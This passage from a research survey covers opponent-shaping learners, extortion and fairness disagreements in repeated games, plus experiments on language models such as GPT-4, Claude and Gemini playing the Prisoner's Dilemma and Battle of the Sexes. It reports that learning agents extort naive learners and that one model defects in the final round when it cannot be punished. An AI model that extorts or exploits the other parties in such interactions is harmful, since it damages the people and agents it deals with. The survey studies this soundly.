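| Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS | 0.99 | 1.49 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| Chicken, LOLA | −85.96 | 0.94 | −0.97 | 0 |
| Chicken, M-FOS | −0.01 | 0.97 | −1.03 | 0 |
| Coin Game, M-FOS | 20.56 | 44.26 | −24.62 | 4.25 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS cooperates almost perfectly with a copy of itself and exploits a naive learner much more harshly than LOLA does. The naive learner gets less than its security value of 0. A fixed extortioner couldn't push a player that responds well below that value, because the player could always defect. But a naive learner changes its strategy in small steps. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates, then switches back and forth between extortion and defection, so the learner always adjusts too late.

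Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that sees its next strategy and plays a best response to it. M-FOS could no longer profit from the opponent's slow learning, and it settled on a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion. It averaged 1.29, the same as the threefold extortioner gets from a player who always cooperates.

M-FOS's result against a copy of itself depends on how it trains. It first trains only against naive learners, and copies of itself gradually replace them. Lu and colleagues introduced this schedule because learners that train against each other from the start often end up in bad equilibria.

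The Chicken results are harder to interpret. Two copies of M-FOS average about 0, which shows only that they rarely crash. They may both swerve, take turns going straight, or settle into a pattern where one copy keeps going straight and the other keeps swerving.

In the game of Chicken, two copies of LOLA crash in about 86 per cent of rounds. After one update, LOLA usually goes straight to make its opponent swerve. This works against a naive learner, but another copy of LOLA also goes straight. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on making LOLA's assumptions consistent, calls this behaviour "arrogant" because LOLA agents expect to shape a naive opponent and don't expect to have to adapt to being shaped themselves.

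Moving first also matters in Chicken. M-FOS normally starts from a random strategy, which gives LOLA time to commit. M-FOS then gets −0.94 and LOLA gets 0.87. When M-FOS can also choose its first strategy, it gets 0.5 and LOLA gets −1.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether a shaper can exploit another kind of shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found no advantage for a second-order LOLA, which is designed for an opponent that uses LOLA. It scored 0.83 against ordinary LOLA, less than the 0.96 that a copy of LOLA gets. They took this as early evidence that a pair of LOLA learners is stable. Lu and colleagues weakened that conclusion with M-FOS, which scored 1.27 against LOLA and left it with −0.09, but only with one of the two training methods they tried. With the other, M-FOS scored 0.97 and LOLA scored 0.98.

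### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Because an extortioner rewards cooperation, it can extort a naive learner and still learn to cooperate with its copy. Cooperating once with the threefold extortioner lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and raises its expected payoff by 10/7 in the next, so a naive learner cooperates more. The naive learner can't demand better terms, so the extortioner can keep its own.

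Two extortioners with fixed strategies drift into mutual defection when they play each other. But if both are still learning, each gains by reciprocating the other's cooperation more often, so both move towards tit-for-tat.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that "learning-aware" agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma first learned to extort naive learners. When two of these agents then trained against each other, their extortionate strategies became cooperative.

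Learning-aware agents needed practice against naive learners to start cooperating. In a mixed group, they came to cooperate even if they had started by always defecting. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection, because no agent could see another one learning and so none discovered that its behaviour could teach cooperation. A designer who wants copies of an agent to cooperate with each other may therefore have to train them against agents that aren't copies.

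Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain LOLA's success. LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy. If LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the actual opponent, which may itself be an extortioner, so LOLA has an incentive both to shape and to give way. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner changes so much that LOLA treats the opponent only as something it can shape.

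Two copies of LOLA did worse against each other when they looked further ahead, and with many look-ahead steps both got low payoffs. To see why, Meulemans and colleagues froze a LOLA strategy trained with 20 steps and had a new naive learner play against it. The strategy extorted the newcomer into unequal cooperation, so each copy had been trying to get the larger share, not simply defecting. Adding a second ordinary selfish term to LOLA's update, which makes it respond more to what the opponent is doing now, improved the results.

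Chicken is more dangerous than the Prisoner's Dilemma because one driver can give in to a threat without the other conceding anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving in to an extortioner also moves the pair towards the efficient outcome. In Chicken, two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will keep crashing until one changes its mind.

### Newer shapers

Much recent research is on making shaping work in larger games, where each player is a neural network. Meulemans and colleagues train learning-aware agents with COALA-PG, a method that lets an agent remember several games in a row and credits each action for its effect on later games, after the opponent has learned from it.

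Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Cleanup. Against naive learners, the COALA-PG agent got its partner to do more of the cleaning, but the partner still earned more than it did against the other shaping methods they tried. When two COALA-PG agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly than pairs using those methods. The researchers measured the difference between the two agents' cleaning times, which is more direct evidence of fairness than an average payoff. However, cleaning time only measures effort, and the agents could still differ in how many apples they collect.

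Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a simpler rule. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the player expected on average. An ordinary learner repeats actions with a high advantage for itself. Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t),

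where A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of shaping, and γ is the discount factor. If recent rounds have gone well for the learner, the sum is positive and it favours actions that help the other player. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this produces something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain conditions.

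In the Negotiation Game, two players claim shares of items that they value differently. An item worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other yields a total of 3 if both claim as much as they can, and 5 if the player who values it less claims nothing. Selfish learners claimed everything. Two Advantage Alignment learners also began by claiming everything, but each gradually came to leave the items that the other valued more. They also avoided being exploited by a player that always makes the highest claim, whereas learners trained to maximise the joint reward were exploited.

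Advantage Alignment doesn't aim at equality. Duque and colleagues prove that its shaping term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. A repeated game has many unequal equilibria, and the rule doesn't move two learners away from one they have already reached. With more than two players, the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the other players' advantages, regardless of how they divide the benefit. In a seven-player harvesting game, Duque and colleagues' best agent scored 1.63, while other methods scored at most 0.94, but that score is an average per player and could hide unequal shares. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has since used the method to train language models.

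In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas without special shaping rules. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy that based each move only on the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out and adapt during the game.

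The networks' ability to adapt made them vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. The extortioner got about 0.9 a round with one training method and about 1.25 with another, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Two extortioners trained against each other then moved towards cooperation, though with the second method some pairs later fell back into defection.

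With both methods, networks trained on the full mixture of opponents learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if they never met the fixed strategies or if they could identify their opponent from the start. Knowing the opponent removed the need to adapt, and with it the pressure that led to cooperation. Tossou and colleagues' UCRG, by contrast, needs to know that it is facing a copy.

### When the players' positions differ

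The evidence that shapers treat each other equally comes mainly from symmetric games. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Coin Game give both players the same opportunities, and the Negotiation Game assigns the players' valuations at random. Experiments in these games don't show what two shapers do when one has a lasting advantage.

Tit-for-tat makes the players cooperate equally often, which equalises their payoffs only if cooperation is worth the same to both. In the asymmetric donation game from earlier, player 1 gains 5 when player 2 cooperates, but player 2 gains only 2 when player 1 does. Two shapers that learned tit-for-tat would both cooperate, giving player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

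Player 2 could enforce equal payoffs by cooperating half the time after player 1 cooperates and never after player 1 defects. If player 1 then always cooperates, each gets the egalitarian payoff of 1.5. Player 1 couldn't enforce equality, because if player 2 always cooperates, player 1 gets at least 4 and player 2 gets at most 1. Dimou and McAvoy likewise find that a player in an asymmetric donation game can sometimes enforce equal payoffs on its own, but can't enforce a division in proportion to the players' costs.

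A player used to getting 4 might reasonably see player 2's strategy as extortion. Player 1 could respond in kind by cooperating only 60 per cent of the time after player 2 cooperates and never after it defects. If player 2 always cooperated, player 1 would then get 4.4 and player 2 would get 0.2. If both players keep to their own strategies, cooperation dies out and both get 0.

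## What happens when two learners hold different standards of fairness?

Cooperation in the asymmetric donation game can also die out when neither player tries to extort the other. Suppose player 1 plays tit-for-tat to enforce the Nash bargaining solution, while player 2 enforces equal payoffs as before. Player 1 then cooperates as often as player 2, but player 2 cooperates only half as often as player 1, so both payoffs fall to zero.

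An algorithm built on either standard could do well in self-play, because it would be playing against a copy that shares its standard. Self-play therefore can't show what happens when the standards differ.

### One game, several fair outcomes

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In one of their games, an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, two friends each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if they go to different ones.

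| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The security values are 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. If the friends go to Bach together in a fraction w of the rounds and to Stravinsky in the rest, player 1 averages 2 + 2w and player 2 averages 2 − w. Their gains over the security values are equal at w = 2/9, the product of the gains is largest at w = 1/2, and the sum of the payoffs is largest at w = 1.

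Suppose player 1 follows the Nash solution and player 2 the egalitarian one, and a public random signal makes their choices match as often as the two plans allow. Both choose Bach in 2/9 of the rounds and Stravinsky in 1/2. In the remaining 5/18, player 1 goes to Bach and player 2 goes to Stravinsky. Player 1 then thinks player 2 has skipped a Bach concert, while player 2 thinks player 1 has gone to Bach out of turn.

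If each player treats the other's play as defection, each tries to hold the other to its security value. Player 1 does this by choosing Bach two thirds of the time, and player 2 by choosing Bach one third of the time.

| What the players do | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 4 | 1 |
| Both follow the Nash solution | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both follow the egalitarian solution | 2.44 | 1.78 |
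| One Nash, one egalitarian, no punishment | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| Both punish | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Player 1 always chooses Bach, player 2 always Stravinsky | 0 | 0 |

Both players do worse under mutual punishment than under any of the three standards. They may also find it hard to stop punishing each other, because their punishing strategies form the randomised equilibrium of the stage game, so neither player can raise its own payoff while the other continues to punish.

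Players can clash even when each uses the standard that favours the other. If player 1 followed the egalitarian solution and player 2 the Nash solution, they would still choose different concerts in 5/18 of the rounds. Two egalitarians can also clash. If one measures gains from (0, 0) instead of the security values, its fair outcome is (2, 2), and it always chooses Stravinsky.

If the payoffs for the two concerts were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, the friends could toss a fair coin each round to choose between them, which would satisfy any impartial standard of fairness.

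### Matched and mismatched learners

Stastny and colleagues compared games that have one obvious way to cooperate (the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game) with games that have several (the repeated concert game and an asymmetric Coin Game). In the asymmetric Coin Game, players can take a "cooperation" coin only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total but favours one player. A more equal standard sometimes lets the other player take a disagreement coin.

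One of the two learning algorithms, LOLA, has no explicit standard of fairness. The other was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. It learns a joint plan that maximises a chosen welfare function and switches to a punishment policy when it detects a defection. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions: the sum of the payoffs, and that sum minus a penalty for inequality in recent rewards.

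In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, learners trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained learners with the same welfare function did slightly worse than learners trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs for the concert game over 40 training runs.

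| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, both maximise the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both penalise inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

In this game, amTFT doesn't classify the other standard as defection, so each learner keeps going to its own concert, and the zeros occur without any punishment. But in the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT mistakes some of the other learner's fair play for defection and punishes it.

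The LOLA results are more worrying for self-play as a test, because both learners use the same algorithm. Most pairs that trained together settled near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), but different training runs reached different outcomes. When learners from separate runs met, they earned about their security values on average. Two copies of an algorithm may therefore hold different standards if they trained in separate runs.

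Which player holds which standard can also matter. In the asymmetric Coin Game, Stastny and colleagues scored pairs from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best outcome under at least one of the two welfare functions. A mismatched pair of amTFT learners scored 0.12 with the standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. This is probably because conflict arises only if the disadvantaged player takes disagreement coins and the other player punishes it for doing so. A disadvantaged player that maximises the total payoff doesn't take those coins, so the other player has no reason to punish it.

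These experiments show that normative disagreement can ruin cooperation, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Stastny and colleagues designed the asymmetric Coin Game to produce such disagreement, and they tested only two welfare functions. In the concert game, they also discarded training runs in which a learner meant to maximise total payoff learned the equal outcome instead, so the two standards differed more clearly than they might in practice.

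### The punishment loop

Copies of a learner can also clash when they share a standard of fairness but pursue it in different ways. DiGiovanni and Zell describe this risk for Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which retaliates for a limited number of rounds after a defection. If two copies push towards "opposite" cooperative solutions, each may treat the other as constantly defecting and keep punishing it indefinitely to make it comply.

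Chicken shows how such a loop could work. Suppose two drivers agree to take turns going straight, but each thinks the odd rounds are theirs. They crash in the first round, and each decides that the other has defected. Each punishes the other by going straight in the second round, so they crash again. In the third round, both return to their own schedules and crash once more. They average 0, although each could get at least 0.25 by always swerving.

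Limiting each punishment to one round doesn't end the loop. Punishment is supposed to make a deviator return to the plan, but by its own standard, each driver is already following the plan. DiGiovanni and Zell suggest adding criteria for algorithms that would identify and avoid such situations. They raise the loop as a possibility but don't report an experiment that produced it.

### Agreeing on a standard in advance

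The most direct remedy is for designers to agree on a welfare function before they deploy their learners. Clifton and Riché point out that they can do this even if they don't yet know the environment. In the concert game, as in Game A, a user who is equally likely to be either player does better under almost any agreement than under none. That user averages at least 2.11 under each of the three standards, but only 1 under mutual punishment.

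A designer who knows that their user will always be player 1 has more reason to argue for maximising the total, because player 1 gets 1.56 more per round when both players do this than under the egalitarian solution. Negotiations over the standard could therefore fail for the same reason that play without a standard can.

Designers who agree on a standard of fairness must also agree on the disagreement point and the units, and even then several plans may be equally good. Clifton and Riché had to add a preference for more random play to their learners' objective to single out one plan. Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become intractable as systems grow more complex, and call for methods that achieve most of the benefit with little communication.

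A shared signal can help once the players have a rule. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), an external device tells both agents which joint plan to follow, which prevents mismatched decisions. But someone still has to choose among the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses ways to get AI developers to coordinate, such as raising awareness of the problem and making agreements easier to reach.

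### Accepting more than one standard

Designers who haven't agreed on a standard of fairness can still build learners that accept more than one. Stastny and colleagues call a policy *norm-adaptive* if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the opponent seems to be following a different welfare function, the learner picks again from its set. It punishes only if the opponent's behaviour looks like real defection.

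In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two learners' sets shared no welfare function. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when the inequality-averse learner accepted both standards, and 0.91 when the total-maximising learner did. These scores don't show which learner gave way, since in the concert game, for example, both (4, 1) and (2, 2) would count as perfect.

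Learners that accept more standards can also take longer to settle on one. If two learners accept the same n standards and each picks one at random until they match, each attempt has a 1/n chance of success. On average, they fail once before matching if there are two standards, and three times if there are four.

The greater drawback is that a flexible learner gives its opponent a reason to be inflexible. In their earlier draft, Stastny and colleagues let players announce which standards they accept. If the players accept any of the same standards, they choose one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its own favourite. The table omits the option of accepting only the other player's favourite, which is never better than accepting both.

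| | Player 2 accepts both | Player 2 accepts only equality |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only the highest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. If player 2 accepts both standards, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the one that favours it. Likewise, if player 1 accepts both, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. If both insist, they both get nothing. In the randomised equilibrium, each insists a third of the time, so they clash in one game out of nine, and player 1 averages 2.67 while player 2 averages 1.33.

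Stastny and colleagues argue that when a learner adds standards to the one it already accepts, neither player is worse off. This is true in the table if the opponent accepts only one standard. But if player 2 accepts both, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 when player 1 starts accepting both too.

A more sophisticated way of adapting can't remove this trade-off. Suppose a total-maximising policy could earn player 1 a payoff of 3 against player 2's equality policy. If both players used the equality policy, they would get 2 each, so player 1 could gain by switching and the pair would not be in equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues use this kind of argument to limit what policies can earn in a mismatch if each standard is to remain an equilibrium. When each player holds the standard it prefers, neither can get more than it would if both used the other's standard. Here the limit is 2 for player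 1 and 1 for player 2. They could reach it by going to Bach together in a third of the rounds, to Stravinsky together in another third, and deliberately to different concerts in the rest. Wasting those last rounds leaves neither player with a reason to claim a different standard.

A learner that accepts several standards of fairness is safer than one that gives in to every demand. If two possible outcomes pay (15, 10) and (1, 11), for example, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher, so a learner can refuse it and still accept a wide range of standards. In the concert game, if player 2 accepts both standards and player 1 insists on the highest total, player 2 gets at least 1, which is more than its security value.

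Players could also try to make clashes less harmful. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that can base their decisions on each other's inner workings. If their default choices lead to an inefficient outcome, the programs can renegotiate to seek one that is better for both. But there may be several such improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) treats the choice among them as another bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. It finds that allowing the players to pay each other tends to make this problem harder, because payments let them compete over how to divide the gains.

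### Milder punishment

Shorter punishments reduce the damage from a misunderstanding. Suppose the Nash and egalitarian players in the concert game punish for a fixed number of rounds after each clash, then return to their own plans. They follow their plans for 3.6 rounds on average before clashing again.

| Rounds of punishment | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
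| 10 | 1.48 | 0.81 |
| Permanent | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Even without punishment, both players get less than they would if they shared either standard, because they still go to different concerts. Milder punishment only gives them time to resolve the disagreement.

In this game, the two learners would lose nothing by giving up punishment, since neither gains by leaving the other alone at a concert. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they would still need threats to deter defection. The limited punishments that Clifton and Riché favour also require more careful design than permanent ones. The learner has to estimate its punishment policy accurately, and each punishment has to last long enough for the opponent's average payoff to fall to the intended level.

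*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests changing training data or methods to make AI agents less vengeful. The agents would still need to retaliate enough to discourage exploitation.

### Recent tests

*NormGym* (2026) tests part of this problem. It places a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm that the newcomer must infer from what others do and punish. A norm-adaptive learner needs this skill, but the community already agrees on its norm, so the newcomer only has to adapt to it.

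In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two language models negotiated over hospital resources for eight patients. One model was given documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice. The other had no assigned framework or was told to favour certain demographic groups. After three rounds of debate, the joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither model would have met alone. This is encouraging, but only one side had an ethical framework, and neither had a payoff of its own at stake. A closer test would give each side a different defensible standard and lower both sides' payoffs if they disagreed.

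## Do language models play repeated games fairly?

The language models in the hospital negotiation differ from the learners in earlier sections. A language model first learns to predict text, then its developer trains it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In a typical experiment, a researcher describes a stage game in a prompt, asks for a choice, adds the result to the prompt and asks again. The model can respond to the history it reads, but its network doesn't change during the game.

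Such a test shows what dispositions a model acquired in training and how a particular prompt brings them out. It doesn't show what two copies would learn from playing thousands of rounds against each other. Self-play here means only that the same model answers for both players, in separate conversations.

### GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All five date from 2022 or 2023, and their developers have since replaced them. The models played 144 two-player, two-action games, each for ten rounds. Each model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

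Akata and colleagues report that the models did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in games like Battle of the Sexes. They scored each model by dividing its total payoff by the most it could have received if both players had tried to maximise that payoff. Under this measure, exploiting a cooperator scores higher than cooperating with one. In their main Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. A player therefore scores 0.8 if both always cooperate and 1 if it always defects against a cooperator.

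The results for individual pairs are more useful. The table gives each model's total over ten rounds.

| Model | Against a copy | Against a script that always defects | Against a script that defects once, then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80 | 45 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| text-davinci-002 | 80 | 0 | 72 |
| text-davinci-003 | 77 | 20 | 74 |
| Claude 2 | 53 | 40 | 88 |

Three of the models cooperated perfectly with copies of themselves, but for different reasons. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated with everyone, including the script that always defected. GPT-4 cooperated until the other player defected and then defected for the rest of the game, even if the other player went back to cooperating.

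GPT-4 is unforgiving, as Akata and colleagues say, but their other description, "selfish", is too strong. Two copies of GPT-4 never defected against each other, even in the last round, when a selfish player would have gained 2 by defecting. GPT-4 also cooperated throughout with a script that always cooperated, although it could have exploited the script.

GPT-4's behaviour was easy to change through the prompt. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after a defection. It defected in every round when told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

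### Coordinating without taking turns

In Akata and colleagues' version of Battle of the Sexes, the players get 10 and 7 points if both choose football, 7 and 10 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. If they alternated together between football and ballet for ten rounds, each would get 85 points. People often settle into this pattern, so Akata and colleagues also wrote a script that alternates between the two options.

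GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against this script, even though it correctly predicted the script's moves from round 5 when asked to. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it alternated from round 5.

| Player 1 and player 2 | Rounds coordinated | Player 1's total | Player 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the alternating script | 50% | 50 | 35 |
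| Predict-first GPT-4 and the alternating script | 80% | 71 | 65 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 60% | probably 42 | probably 60 |
| Two copies of predict-first GPT-4 | 100% | 100 | 70 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 100% | 85 | 85 |

Predicting each other's moves first made the copies' play efficient but not fair. They chose player 1's favourite option in all ten rounds, so player 2 scored 15 points less than it would have by taking turns. A prediction helps a player match the other's move, whichever option that is.

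These totals come from very few games, and GPT-4's play could vary for no clear reason. As player 2, it faced four opponents that all chose football in every round. It never coordinated with two of them, but it coordinated with the third in 10 per cent of rounds and with the fourth in 60 per cent.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the predict-first version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores barely changed.

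Later studies also found that agents can coordinate without sharing the gains equally. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and Dudek, 2026) examined agents that run the same model but can't communicate. In a game where matching pays 3 to the player who prefers the chosen option and 2 to the other, two agents both picked option A and got (3, 2). Players who randomised as in the mixed equilibrium would have averaged only 1.2 each. Both agents benefited from their shared tendency to pick A, but the player who preferred A gained more.

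*FAIRGAME* (2025) reports on newer models playing a repeated Battle of the Sexes. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o was moderately successful, and Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. But players can coordinate perfectly whether they take turns or one of them always gets its favourite.

Predicting the other player can also backfire when both players do it. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes this in pairs of agents that could see only one past round. After a failure, each agent expected the other to change its choice, so neither changed and they failed again. Identical copies have the same difficulty in Chicken.

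### Newer models disagree about cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were current in early 2026. In the cooperation games, which include several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

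These two rates aren't directly comparable. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed scripts. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against scripts, with one trial for each combination of game and script. So the study has no self-play results for most of the strongest models.

It is more informative to look at how each model responded to its opponent's previous move.

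| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its opponent did. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano would therefore receive almost equal payoffs, but each would average only about 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3.

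Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated through round 9 and then always defected in round 10, when nobody could punish it. When two copies play this way, they average 2.8 each, so the final defection does little harm. But against a player who cooperates to the end, the late defector averages 3.2 and the other player 2.7.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, because it still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. He also notes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. Its usual response rates would produce the same figure if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Its cooperation rate could therefore have fallen from nearly 100 per cent in round 1 because scripted opponents defected, without any change of strategy at the end.

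The cheaper models faced comparable opponents, so their results show more clearly how quickly such findings can go out of date. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano), while that of Google's rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash). A designer can't assume that the next version of a model will cooperate with copies of itself as often as the last one did.

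Affonso also tested bargaining. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered the other player 40 to 50 per cent of the total, compared with an average of about 40 per cent for people. In a second game, both players demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 tokens on average. In self-play, two copies that each demanded 41 would get equal shares but leave 18 tokens unclaimed, and lower demands would waste more. OpenAI's newest models offered less in the ultimatum game and demanded more in the second.

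The models were also cautious in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 had risk-taking scores, which are based on how often a model went straight, below 0.09. When copies of a model that nearly always swerves play each other, they get equal payoffs but miss the gains from taking turns. A more aggressive opponent would also find them easy to exploit.

### How further training changes play

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model from different stages of training to see where these dispositions come from. It covered seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The *base* version has learned only to predict text. The *fine-tuned* version has also learned from example answers, and the *aligned* version was trained further on preferences or rewards. Groups of copies played for 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round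 after each one.

The table shows how often the copies cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds. It uses the payoffs most favourable to cooperation in each game.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Pay to help two other players | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
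| Volunteer for the group | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

In the third game, a group's average payoff is proportional to its cooperation rate. The aligned copies therefore obtained about 12 per cent of the available gains, compared with 54 per cent for the base copies.

Across six games, raising the number of past rounds the models could see from 2 to 40 lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and 11 in the aligned ones, but by only 1 in the base models. One possible reason is that an old defection stays in view for longer, which gives the copies more reason to retaliate.

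In the helping game, the base models' cooperation rate stayed close to 54 per cent even when the benefit of helping fell from 2.4 times the cost to 1.1 times, so the payoffs may have had little influence on their choices. The trained models cooperated less when cooperation became less worthwhile, which suggests that they understood the game better. These results therefore don't show that the base models are fairer.

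A group's cooperation rate also doesn't show how its members share the burden. In the volunteering game, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, and any extra volunteers lower their own payoffs without helping anyone. If three players took turns, each would volunteer a third of the time. The group's rate would be the same if one player volunteered in every round and the other two never did, so a fall in volunteering could mean fewer unnecessary volunteers, a less fair split of the burden, or both.

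### Training models in self-play

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested whether self-play training makes models fairer. The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each copy of a model only for its own payoff. The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, and every family ended up playing greedily in all three. Before training, the models had earned more than the payoff for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so self-play removed some of the cooperation they had started with.

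In one of the division games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines which player values the coins at 10 each and which at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims.

If both players claim all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more, that player gets 100 and the other gets 0, for an average of 50. Each player should have the better hand about half the time, so the efficient plan amounts to taking turns at random.

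The researchers trained some models to maximize their own payoff, some to maximize the total payoff, and some with Advantage Alignment, which rewards a learner for helping partners after good rounds and hurting them after bad ones. The Advantage Alignment models all came from the Qwen 2.5 family. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| First player and second player | First player | Second player |
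|---|---|---|
| Both trained on their own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both trained on the total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the total, trained on own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Both trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, trained on own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
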